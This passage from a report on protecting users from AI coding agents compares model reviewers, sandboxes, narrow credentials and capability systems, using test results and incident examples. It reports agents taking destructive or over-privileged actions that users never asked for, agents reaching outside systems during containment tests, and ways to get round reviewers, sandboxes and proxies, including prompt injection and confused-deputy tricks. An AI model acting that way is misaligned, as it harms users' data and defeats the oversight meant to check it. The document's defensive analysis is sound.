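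The Codex reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's does. It sees a shortened record of the conversation, which includes the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. It could therefore check whether a job number came from a real list. But it may also read an attacker's text or the agent's mistaken account of what it is doing.

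After a denial, Codex also tells the agent not to pursue the same result through a workaround. It stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one exact action for one retry. The reviewer takes this approval into account but may still refuse.

### What auto mode missed in March

Before release, Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

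| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the filter's false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had flagged. The 17 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. If those were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 9 to 30 percent.

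Suppose that 10 of an agent's next 10,000 actions are dangerous. This number is invented, since nobody has published the real one. With the March rates for both stages, the reviewer would make these mistakes:

9,990 × 0.4% ≈ 40 harmless actions blocked

10 × 17% ≈ 2 dangerous actions missed

The reviewer would catch the other 8. Only about one in six blocks would be correct, despite the very low false-positive rate, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones. A user who checks the blocks will mostly find false alarms and may start approving blocked actions without reading them, which brings back the fatigue the reviewer was meant to relieve.

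In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, as with the forced push described earlier. In some cases the user had approved a similar action, and the reviewer treated that as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

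In an independent test, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in April and examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the actions it should have stopped, compared with Anthropic's 17 percent. Some of these misses may not be errors of judgment, since edits inside the project don't go to the reviewer. The two results don't contradict each other, because ordinary work contains fewer ambiguous requests. The test does suggest that auto mode is weakest when the user hasn't said exactly what the agent may touch, as in many of the clean-up accidents.

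### The test against human reviewers

In August, Anthropic published a direct comparison with people. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about approvals.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed, so requiring their approval as a second check would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

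Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why more than four in five testers approved the command near the start. They may not have understood it, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment that contained none of their own work.

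People did better in Yan's study, where participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones. They had only 18 decisions to make, and each prompt described the action in plain words instead of showing a command. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered, but the other study's 13.6 percent is clearly not a fixed limit on human attention.

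The test may also have favored auto mode, because a dangerous command that suddenly replaces an ordinary one has nothing to do with the user's request. Overeager actions are harder to judge because they usually help with the task, and the conversation often contains something that looks like permission. Even so, auto mode allowed 116 clearly dangerous commands in the test.

### Evidence from real sessions and attacks

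Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only those from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

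These sessions involved real work, which the August experiment did not, but Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random. People who handle live databases may prefer to approve actions themselves, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes systems. Serious accidents would then be more common in their sessions, whichever mode was safer. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flagged. If it flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower in that mode even if auto mode prevented no harm.

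Apollo Research's test used synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. During a two-week pilot, Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic made the changes described earlier to the reviewer. Apollo then tested the reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. The fall in the miss rate from 12 to 7 percent, mentioned earlier, covers both groups.

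This result is stronger evidence than a repeat of the first test would have been, because the attacks were unseen. Anthropic warns that 7 percent is not the miss rate for ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses.

OpenAI's published tests of Auto-review rely mostly on synthetic cases. Auto-review denied 90.3 percent of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It also denied 99.3 percent of prompt injection cases involving malicious code or stolen data, but only 90.2 percent when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious.

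The 90.3 percent doesn't show that Auto-review is better than auto mode, which caught 83 percent of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test in March. The two tests used different kinds of cases, since OpenAI generated its own and Anthropic collected its from real sessions. OpenAI's test also doesn't measure harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't operate. Trajectory Labs ran the only test of both products on the same attacks. Auto mode had the lower rate of successful injections, but the Claude models resisted almost all of the attacks without it.

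### How much to rely on a second model

The case for model reviewers is strongest when the alternative is a tired user or no check at all. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off the prompts, and gives examples from its own work of actions the reviewer stopped. In one, Claude tried to end processes in about 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account.

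Anthropic said in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. In August, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Willison raised a different objection in *Auto mode for Claude Code* when the feature launched. He doubts protections that rely on a model because they are non-deterministic. The same action may pass once and fail another time, so nobody can list in advance what the model will allow. OpenAI acknowledges that Auto-review trades determinism for flexibility and says it is not a security guarantee. Its testers found cases where the reviewer "could be misled into approving commands". Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could make a dangerous request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox without making a request.

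After the August study, Willison agreed that a model reviewer is better than asking people to approve each action. But he pointed to the 11 percent that auto mode missed and asked for more independent confirmation that auto mode resists prompt injection. In his example, a package's instructions say to download model files with a helper program before running the tests. If the helper steals data, the command that runs it still looks like normal setup. Willison therefore prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

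His request for independent evidence is reasonable, because Anthropic commissioned or ran the August tests of its own product and profits when agents work longer without interruption. It did publish unflattering results, including the 17 percent figure, but the outside studies are less favorable to model reviewers. Ji and colleagues found a far higher miss rate, and Yan found no clear advantage for a reviewer that left the final decision to the user.

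Together, the tests support using a reviewer in place of approval prompts that nobody reads, but not relying on one alone to protect anything irreplaceable that the agent can access. A company that runs thousands of agent actions a day should expect some dangerous ones to get through, and needs other limits on the damage they can do.

### Where auto mode is now the default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) reported in late September that version 2.1.283 had extended this to every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

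*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on November 12, confirms the wider default and lists the exceptions. Sessions still start in Manual mode when another program runs Claude Code without a user present, or when an organization uses the configuration for American health data. Users who had already chosen a different default can keep it. In sessions without a user, the harness denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

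Codex users have to turn on Auto-review themselves. In August, *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) reported a new option for doing so when they start the program from the command line.

A user who wants to approve certain actions can keep auto mode and add an ask rule, such as one for every push to a server. The harness applies that rule before the command reaches the reviewer, so the reviewer can't approve a matching push on its own.

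## Sandboxes, virtual machines and network limits

A reviewer must predict what a command will do before it runs. A sandbox makes that prediction less important because the operating system blocks certain actions while the command runs. It can stop a malicious script or a command with a faulty path even if nobody recognized the danger. The sandbox also blocks harmless actions that break its rules, and it can't prevent damage from actions the rules allow.

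### One command inside a sandbox

Suppose the agent in the quarterly report example runs a script to pull figures from the supplier's spreadsheet. If the harness uses a sandbox, it has the operating system start the script with reduced rights, so the script can write only in the workspace and a temporary folder and has no direct route to the internet.

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. When a script saves new figures in a report, the kernel checks that the report is in the agent's workspace and allows the write. If the script then tries to delete a file on the user's desktop, the kernel blocks the deletion and returns an error.

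The script may start other programs, such as git or a file converter. These child processes inherit the script's limits, as do any programs they start. Otherwise the script could escape its limits by running another program to do the job.

If the script tries to reach a website, the sandbox either cuts the connection or sends it through a proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and compares the site's name with the outbound allowlist. In Claude Code, this list starts empty, and the user has to approve each new site. In auto mode, the agent instead names the sites a command needs, and the model reviewer judges them together with the command. If it approves them, the approval applies only to that command.

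A sandbox would have limited some of the accidents described earlier. When Claude Code ran the delete command that ended in a tilde, it could still have deleted project folders in the workspace, but the kernel would have blocked it from deleting the rest of the home folder. A user who starts the agent in the home folder loses this protection, because the whole folder is then the workspace.

### The tools that enforce the limits

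Sandboxes for coding agents mostly use four existing tools.

| Tool | System | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | macOS | The files a program can read or write, the connections it can open, and whether it can control other applications |
| Bubblewrap | Linux | What the program can see, usually a read-only disk with a few writable folders, its own list of processes and a network with no outside connection |
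| Landlock | Linux | Access to files and folders, the network ports a program can use for ordinary (TCP) connections, and contact with processes outside the sandbox |
| Seccomp | Linux | The kinds of system call a program can make |

Developers combine these tools because each leaves gaps. Landlock can restrict a program to certain folders, but *Sandlock* notes that it doesn't cover UDP traffic, which computers normally use to look up website names. Seccomp can block a whole kind of system call, but it is poorly suited to checking whether a particular file is in the workspace. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one agent that now relies on bubblewrap and keeps Landlock only as a fallback.

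Windows has no ready-made equivalent that suits a coding agent. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes three built-in features that OpenAI considered and rejected. AppContainer is for programs whose access needs are known in advance, and an agent's aren't. Windows Sandbox opens a temporary desktop separate from the user's real project, and Windows Home doesn't include it. Integrity labels could have confined Codex's writes to the workspace, but they would also have opened the workspace to every other low-trust program on the computer.

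OpenAI's first version of its own Windows sandbox for Codex limited file writes well, but its network limit was much weaker. Windows allowed a write only if both the user and a special sandbox identity had permission for that location. To limit network access, Codex changed settings that programs read when they start, so that common tools would send their traffic to a dead address. Wiesen calls this limit "advisory" because a program could ignore the settings and open its own connection. Malware would ignore them deliberately, and some legitimate programs ignore them because their developers never added support for them.

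The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. Setting it up requires administrator rights. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* still listed the weaker version as an option.

Claude Code uses similar settings to direct programs to its proxy, but a program can't bypass the proxy by ignoring them. On Linux, a sandboxed command has no other connection to the outside, and on macOS, Seatbelt blocks the alternatives. Most database programs don't read these settings, so they can't connect even to a server the user has allowed.

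### Why file limits and network limits need each other

A sandbox that limits only file writes or only network access is easy to get around. If commands can reach any website, a hijacked agent can read a login key and upload it without changing any files. If the network is blocked but commands can write anywhere, a script can add a line to a file that another program will run later, such as the shell's startup file, which runs when the user opens a terminal. That line then runs outside the sandbox, with the user's full rights and a working network connection.

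Some files of this kind are in the workspace itself. Anthropic's sandbox therefore blocks writes to Claude Code's own settings, the code editor's settings and git's hooks, even in folders where the agent can otherwise write. Codex makes the whole .git folder read-only. This stops a runaway deletion in the workspace from destroying local commits, but the agent has to leave the sandbox to make new ones. Claude Code protects only the hooks and configuration inside .git, so a sandboxed command can make commits but could also delete existing ones.

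By default, both products let sandboxed commands read almost any file on the computer, including files that hold credentials, so the network limit has to prevent theft on its own. Claude Code users can block access to particular files, or hide the home folder and other places where people keep their files.

A sandbox also doesn't stop the harness from sending what the agent reads to the company that runs the model, as Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* points out. Someone who must keep a document from every outside company has to keep it from the agent too.

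### Three designs and what they cost

In May 2026, Anthropic compared the designs of three of its products, which have different kinds of users.

| | Temporary container on a server | Process sandbox on the user's machine | Virtual machine with chosen folders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
| What code run by the agent can reach | Files in the session | The workspace for writing, most of the disk for reading, and allowed sites | The connected folders and allowed sites |
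| Cost | Starting the container; no lasting workspace | Little delay | Starting a second operating system |
| What the user must understand | Nothing about commands | Shell commands, when the agent asks for an exception | Which folders to connect |

A container separates a program from the rest of a computer but normally shares the computer's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let the program escape. On claude.ai, Anthropic adds gVisor, a substitute kernel that handles the program's system calls. A mistaken deletion in this container can't affect the user's disk, but the agent also can't organize the user's folders. Anthropic's main concern with this design was protecting its own servers and keeping customers apart.

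Claude Code's process sandbox works on the user's real files, but it limits the harm a command can do, so the harness can run commands inside it without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use. This figure does not measure how many accidents the sandbox prevented. People outside Anthropic may see a smaller drop in prompts if their work needs access to more websites or folders.

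In this design, sandboxed commands can write only to the local workspace, but they can read files outside it, and some of the agent's other tools don't run in the sandbox. Anthropic's statement that the design limits damage to the local workspace is therefore accurate only for what sandboxed commands can write.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, files and processes. Anthropic chose one for Cowork because office workers can't be expected to judge a command that finds and deletes temporary files, so the boundary couldn't depend on them approving commands. Two of Cowork's six main protections work from outside the virtual machine, so they should remain effective even if the agent gains full control inside it.

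At first, Anthropic ran the whole Cowork agent inside the virtual machine, so no program outside could grant exceptions. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't do anything, even help the user fix the problem. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confines that code.

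Anthropic also moved the tool servers that users install locally out of the virtual machine, since some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. The virtual machine no longer limits these servers, and Anthropic treats them like any other software a user installs. An office worker who adds one may not realize that it runs outside the virtual machine.

Stronger isolation tends to start more slowly. *Sandlock* gives start-up times of about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker (a small virtual machine), 200 for gVisor and 300 for one form of Docker, a widely used container system. These figures come from the developers of a competing tool, which they say takes about 6. If a harness started a new sandbox for each of 200 commands, the total delay would be:

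Docker: 200 × 0.3 s = 60 s

Bubblewrap: 200 × 0.03 s = 6 s

A harness can avoid most of this delay by keeping one container open for the whole session. But a harmful command can then affect every command that follows it.

### What is on by default

Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default, which limits writes to the workspace and temporary folders and blocks network access. If git doesn't track the folder, OpenAI recommends read-only access, which is sensible because the user would have no commits to return to.

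As of May 2026, turning on network access in Codex let commands reach any site unless the user also turned on a separate proxy feature and listed the permitted domains. Some users may not expect such broad access. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex can download packages during setup, but the agent then works offline unless the user allows internet access.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Auto mode is now the usual default, so a new Claude Code session normally has a model reviewer but no sandbox. A new Codex session has a sandbox, and the user reviews requests to leave it.

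The Claude Code sandbox works on macOS, Linux and WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows, but not on Windows itself. Two of the largest losses described earlier, 48,218 project files in September 2026 and 116 GB in October, happened to Claude Code users on Windows.

If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, even when the sandbox is turned on. Organizations can configure the program not to start in that case. Users can check that the sandbox is running by asking Claude to create a file outside the workspace, which should fail.

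*Harness Engineering* found that other agents differ in how they restrict commands. Gemini CLI has its own operating-system sandbox, while OpenCode relies on rules about commands. Hermes has no isolation of its own and depends on the environment where its commands run. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Hermes is one of the largest systems in the study. A built-in sandbox takes thousands of lines of code, and some developers have put that effort into other defenses.

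### What a shell sandbox leaves out

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic lists several things that run outside it:

- the built-in tools for reading, writing and editing files
- the built-in tools for searching the web and fetching pages
- hooks
- tool servers on the user's machine
- other helper programs, such as the command that fills in the status line

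Permission rules govern the agent's built-in tools, so a sandbox setting may not apply where a user expects. If the user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a key file, the file-reading tool can still open it. The sandbox's outbound allowlist doesn't limit the page-fetching tool either. An agent could read a secret with one built-in tool and send it out with another, unless a permission rule or a reviewer stopped it.

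*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that a sandbox works only if every relevant effect passes through it. Its example is IronClaw, an agent that runs tools in a confined environment when it calls them directly but not when it calls them through a tool server.

The developers of PI, one of the agents in *Harness Engineering*, left out a partial sandbox because it "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary." The objection is reasonable, since a user who believes the sandbox covers everything may approve actions they would otherwise question. But a partial sandbox can still stop a clean-up command from emptying the home folder, and many of the accidents described earlier began with a shell command. Including a partial sandbox and clearly listing what it doesn't cover seems better than leaving it out.

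Users can also isolate all of Claude Code, including its file tools, hooks and tool servers, by running it in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime program. Anthropic says that the shell sandbox alone is not enough for unattended work, and that sessions with permission checks switched off should always run in one of these three environments.

On Linux, the sandbox runtime makes its list of protected files when it starts, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent downloads later in the session. Anthropic advises users to inspect any downloaded repositories after an unattended run, because a changed settings file could cause code to run outside the sandbox the next time they start the agent.

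### Ways back out

Real work often needs something that a sandbox blocks, so most products allow exceptions. If a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, and the user or the model reviewer normally decides whether to allow it.

In Claude Code, an existing allow rule that matches a command also approves running it again without the sandbox. Someone who once allowed all commands of a certain kind to avoid prompts may therefore have also allowed those commands to run outside the sandbox. Anthropic provides a strict setting that turns off these repeat attempts.

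Users can also exclude programs that don't work in the sandbox, such as Docker. An excluded program runs outside the sandbox with the user's full rights. If it acts on a file that the agent can edit, the agent could write instructions in that file for the program to carry out. Anthropic recommends excluding a few specific commands instead of a whole program.

A sandboxed command can also escape by getting a program outside the sandbox to act for it, which is another case of the confused deputy problem. On macOS, for example, a command that can send control messages to other applications could make one of them run something outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox blocks these messages by default, but users can allow them.

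In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their own agents had reached outside systems during tests that should have kept them contained.

### Names that lead somewhere else

The software has to follow a symbolic link to its target before checking whether the path is allowed. This can still fail if another program replaces an ordinary folder with a link between the check and the write. *Sandlock* avoids the problem by leaving path rules to Landlock, so the kernel checks the real location as part of opening the file.

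Website names have the same weakness, because whoever controls a name can change the numerical address it leads to. An attacker could point an allowed name at a service on the user's own machine, and that service may trust any request from the same computer. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to any address an allowed name led to. It now refuses names that lead only to the user's machine or to certain other local addresses.

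Codex makes a similar check when its proxy is on, but OpenAI says this reduces the risk without eliminating it. Sandlock looks up each allowed name once, when the sandbox starts, and uses the same address afterwards. A long-running command could therefore lose its connection if a legitimate site changes address.

### What an allowed domain allows

Anthropic now treats each entry on an outbound allowlist as permission to use every function available at that domain. It changed its view after the Cowork case described earlier, in which a file reached an attacker's account through a permitted domain. Similarly, an agent that can reach GitHub to download a package may also be able to publish the user's files there.

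A narrower rule could allow downloads from a site but block uploads to it. Sandlock supports such rules. Because most web traffic is encrypted, however, its proxy can apply them only if the program trusts a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. The proxy can then read everything the program sends, including passwords. Even a download-only rule leaves a small gap, because a program can put data in the address it requests.

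Without decryption, the proxy has to rely on the site name the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might give an allowed name but reach a different site. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic to keep real credentials away from sandboxed commands, but it doesn't filter the contents.

### Standard parts and custom parts

Anthropic reports that the standard components in its products, including gVisor, seccomp and the software that runs the virtual machines, have been dependable, but that its own allowlist proxy failed in the Cowork case. It advises other developers to be wary of custom components, which have not been through the years of attacks that standard ones have survived.

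The advice is sound, but the Cowork case is weak support for it. The proxy checked only the destination, as Anthropic had designed it to. A well-tested proxy from another company would have let the same upload through with the same rule. Anthropic fixed the faulty rule with another custom proxy.

Developers often have to write parts of a sandbox themselves. Wiesen's team had to write separate programs to set up the Windows sandbox and start commands in it, but relied on Windows's own file permissions and firewall to enforce the restrictions. This limits the damage a mistake in the new code can do, though that code still has to set the permissions and firewall rules correctly.

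### Isolation also blocks the company's view

Many companies install monitoring software on employees' computers to look for signs of an attack, such as a program that suddenly reads hundreds of files. This software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic writes that the whole machine looks like a single opaque process, because the boundary that confines the agent also blocks the monitoring software.

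Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records of what happened in Cowork, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A security team that reads the records an hour later can investigate a leak but not stop it. Some companies also have rules requiring them to monitor every computer, so they may have to turn down the more strongly isolated product.

A process sandbox has less of this problem because its commands run as ordinary processes on the user's computer, where monitoring software can normally see them. But it is a weaker boundary, and the user has to judge more requests. Anthropic advises developers building a similar system to discuss the problem with security teams early.

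### Harm that stays within the limits

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that sandboxing ensures "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated", but its current documentation describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary." The earlier claim was too strong even for a sandbox that works perfectly, because an agent needs some access to be useful.

The agent in the quarterly report example needs to change the report, so a virtual machine wouldn't stop it from entering the wrong total, replacing a formula with a number or deleting both files. Protection against this damage has to come from backups and review, or from more limited file access, such as Cowork's mode without deletion.

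Harmful output can also leave the sandbox with the finished work. Suppose a hidden instruction leads an agent to add malicious code to one of a project's tests. The sandbox limits what the code can do while the agent works, but when the developer later runs the tests in an ordinary terminal, the code runs with the developer's full rights. The developer can reduce this risk by running the tests in a sandbox too, at least until someone has reviewed the changes.

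Data can still leak through a site that the network limits permit. The safest option is to turn the network off for any step that doesn't need it and to keep login keys out of the sandbox.

*Sandlock* argues that a single sandbox can't remove the lethal trifecta when a task needs all three parts, and proposes dividing the task into stages with different limits. In the report example, one stage could open the supplier's spreadsheet with no network and no access to the company's files, and pass on only a table of numbers. A later stage could add those numbers to the report and send it to a colleague without ever reading the supplier's text. If the agent followed an instruction hidden in the spreadsheet, it would have no private data to steal and no way to send anything out, although the supplier could still provide false numbers.

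## Narrow credentials, limited authority and logs

A sandbox can control whether an agent connects to a company's database, but the agent's credential determines what it can do there. An agent that runs as the user inherits all of the user's keys and logins. In the quarterly report example, the agent needs only one folder, but the user's account may also give it access to the payroll system and the company's cloud servers.

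The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) criticizes this arrangement in *Back to the Future* because it gives the agent far more access than the task needs and lets it impersonate the user. If the agent deletes a customer record, the database's log may show only that the user deleted it, even if the user knew nothing about it.

### Credentials that do less

A company can instead give the agent a separate token that permits only certain actions and expires soon. For the quarterly report, the agent might get a token that lets it read one table of sales figures for the next 30 minutes.

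The time limit helps mostly with stolen or forgotten credentials. After the Nx attack, most of the leaked GitHub tokens that Wiz sampled still worked more than a day later, when 30-minute tokens would have expired. But a time limit doesn't prevent damage done before the token expires, and the database deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. The token therefore also needs a limit on what it can do.

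NIST warns that simple access keys tend to cover everything a service offers, work for anyone who has a copy, and end up in settings files and logs. Some newer tokens work only with a second secret that stays with the rightful holder, so a thief who copies just the token can't use it.

Read-only access is a useful limit on agents that query databases. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access much more widely than one that can change live data. The database itself has to enforce this limit. The agent could still leak whatever it can read, so its account should have access only to the tables it needs.

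An agent can also use a credential without having a copy of it. A program outside the sandbox can store the key and add it to the agent's requests, so the agent can't print the key or send it to anyone. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store, and the virtual machine receives a session token with fewer rights. Revoking this token doesn't affect the user's login.

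Keeping the key in a program outside the agent, which adds it to the agent's requests, prevents theft of the key but not misuse. A hijacked agent can still send harmful requests through that program while the session lasts, so the program has to check what each request would do before adding the key.

### Whose identity the agent uses

Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, with the user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a blend of the two. Extending the user's identity is simpler because nobody has to set up another account. A separate identity lets a company give the agent fewer rights, cut off its access without locking out the user, and distinguish the agent's actions from the user's in the logs. NIST favors giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

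A separate identity is dangerous if the agent has more rights than the people who can influence it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical example of this confused deputy problem. A company lets a purchasing agent access its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

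One way to blend the two approaches is to allow only what both the agent and the user may do:

allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions

An agent can be limited to actions that both it and its user are allowed to take. If the agent may read and edit reports, and the user may read reports and salaries, the agent may only read reports while working for that user. A junior employee who may not approve payments then couldn't use the agent to approve one. The rule doesn't help if hidden text hijacks the agent while it is working for someone who may approve payments.

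NIST expects consumer services to have more trouble with agent identity. A shop has little control over the agents its customers use, and if a customer gives an agent their password, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer.

### How CapScope grants permissions

Credentials limit what an agent can do at outside services. Capability-based designs also limit what it can do with local files and commands, which make up most of a coding agent's work. A capability is a specific permission, such as writing in one folder, that ordinary code grants and stores outside the model's input. A hidden instruction may lead the model to request an action, but it can't create the permission that action needs.

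In CapScope, the system from Bouras and colleagues described earlier, each capability has two parts:

capability = (type of effect, scope)

Each capability lets the agent read, write or run commands within a set scope. The scope is a file or folder for reading and writing, and a list of permitted commands for running them. Before each tool call, the harness checks whether the agent holds a capability that covers the call. If not, it blocks the call and tells the model.

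CapScope sets the limits before any agent reads the repository's files. A separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into fixed limits for the whole task, which only the user can raise. One weakness, which Bouras and colleagues did not test, is that contributors could try to influence the prediction through the file names they choose.

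The main agent delegates steps to helper agents and requests permissions for each one. The harness grants only permissions within the ceiling. For example, a helper may receive permission to edit one file when the ceiling covers the whole folder, but never the reverse.

In the earlier example, a tampered test contains a request for a new signing key. One helper runs the tests and another edits the source code. The first helper reads the malicious request but has no write permission, so the harness blocks the change. A single list of permissions for the whole task couldn't block it, because the repair requires permission to edit the source code.

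CapScope splits a compound shell command into its parts and checks each one, so permission to run pytest doesn't cover a second command attached to it. It also rejects command substitution, which inserts one command's output into another command. But it ignores redirections, which save a command's output to a file, so it needs a sandbox to stop a permitted command from using one to overwrite a file.

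### What CapScope stopped and what it cost

The injection test described earlier covered five small Python projects and five places for the planted instructions. Bouras and colleagues ran each combination three times under each of four sets of permissions, for 300 runs.

| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
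| A fixed policy against familiar dangers | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy made for the task and shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed policy made almost no difference. It blocked actions such as reading key files and mass deletion, but the planted instructions were for ordinary work inside the project.

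CapScope worked even though the model requested the planted action in 34 of its 75 runs. Three attacks succeeded, all among the 15 runs where the attack came from AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues write that an attack can still succeed if a helper receives broader permissions than its step needs, or if the planted text influences which permissions the main agent requests for the helper. In both cases, the action still has to fit within the task's ceiling.

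CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the unrestricted agents, a difference that could be due to chance. In two of its seven failures, the initial prediction had left out permission to edit the source code. In two others, the helper that ran the tests found the right fix, but the main agent didn't pass it to a helper that could apply it. The remaining three runs fixed the bug but reached the time limit.

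The delay was a clearer drawback. The average time more than doubled, partly because five runs reached the 15-minute limit, though the median was still 208 seconds. Agents often repeated blocked requests, which a user who was present could have stopped. The drawbacks would probably be greater for large reorganizations of a project, because it is harder to predict which files and commands they will need.

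### Separating the plan from the data

CapScope limits what an agent can do after it has read hostile text. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Debenedetti and colleagues, is meant to prevent such text from affecting which steps the agent takes. Bouras and colleagues describe it as two language models and a custom interpreter that separates control flow (which steps run) from data flow (the information those steps handle). CaMeL's developers tested it on web and email agents, not coding agents.

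Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a PDF and email the result to Maria. A system that separates planning from untrusted data could work like this:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program to open the PDF, get a summary, look up Maria's address in the user's contacts and send the email.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the PDF and writes the summary.
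3. The interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. The summary has the label "PDF" and the address has the label "contacts".
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a rule that the recipient's address must come from the user or the contacts.

If the PDF contains a hidden instruction to send the summary to a stranger, the second model may try to follow it but can't send anything. The program has no step that emails a stranger, and an address taken from the PDF would fail the check. Maria still isn't fully protected, because the PDF could make the summary false or put a harmful link in it.

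The separation is harder to maintain when the task depends on the document's contents. If the user asks the agent to email "the contact person named in the PDF", the address has to come from untrusted text. The system must then block the email, ask the user or accept the risk.

This problem comes up constantly in programming. A planner can't list the steps for "make the failing tests pass" in advance, because each error message affects what the agent should do next. But if the planner reads those messages, untrusted text can influence the plan again.

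Shell commands also make it hard to track where information came from. A script can read ten files, combine their contents and write an eleventh, but the interpreter can detect only that the script ran. To be safe, it would have to treat the new file as untrusted if any of the ten was. In an ordinary repository, nearly everything would soon be labeled untrusted, and a rule against acting on untrusted data would block most of the agent's work.

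### Checking actions or instructing the model

Simpler tools check each action against written rules without working out what the task needs. One such tool, AgentWall (Aravind, 2026), intercepts tool calls before they run. Its policy can allow an action, deny it or prompt the user, and AgentWall logs every decision.

In a scripted test of 14 cases, AgentWall made the expected decision in 13. In the other, it blocked the deletion of a temporary folder instead of asking the user, because the slash at the start of the folder's path triggered a rule against deleting the whole disk. An average decision took about 0.2 milliseconds, so the checks would hardly slow an agent down.

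Aravind did not test a working agent, and most of the dangerous cases were actions the default policy was written to catch, such as reading login keys. CapScope's results suggest that this kind of policy does much worse against plausible requests. AgentWall can also limit the number of calls per minute, which could slow an agent stuck in a loop but wouldn't stop a single command from deleting 50,000 files.

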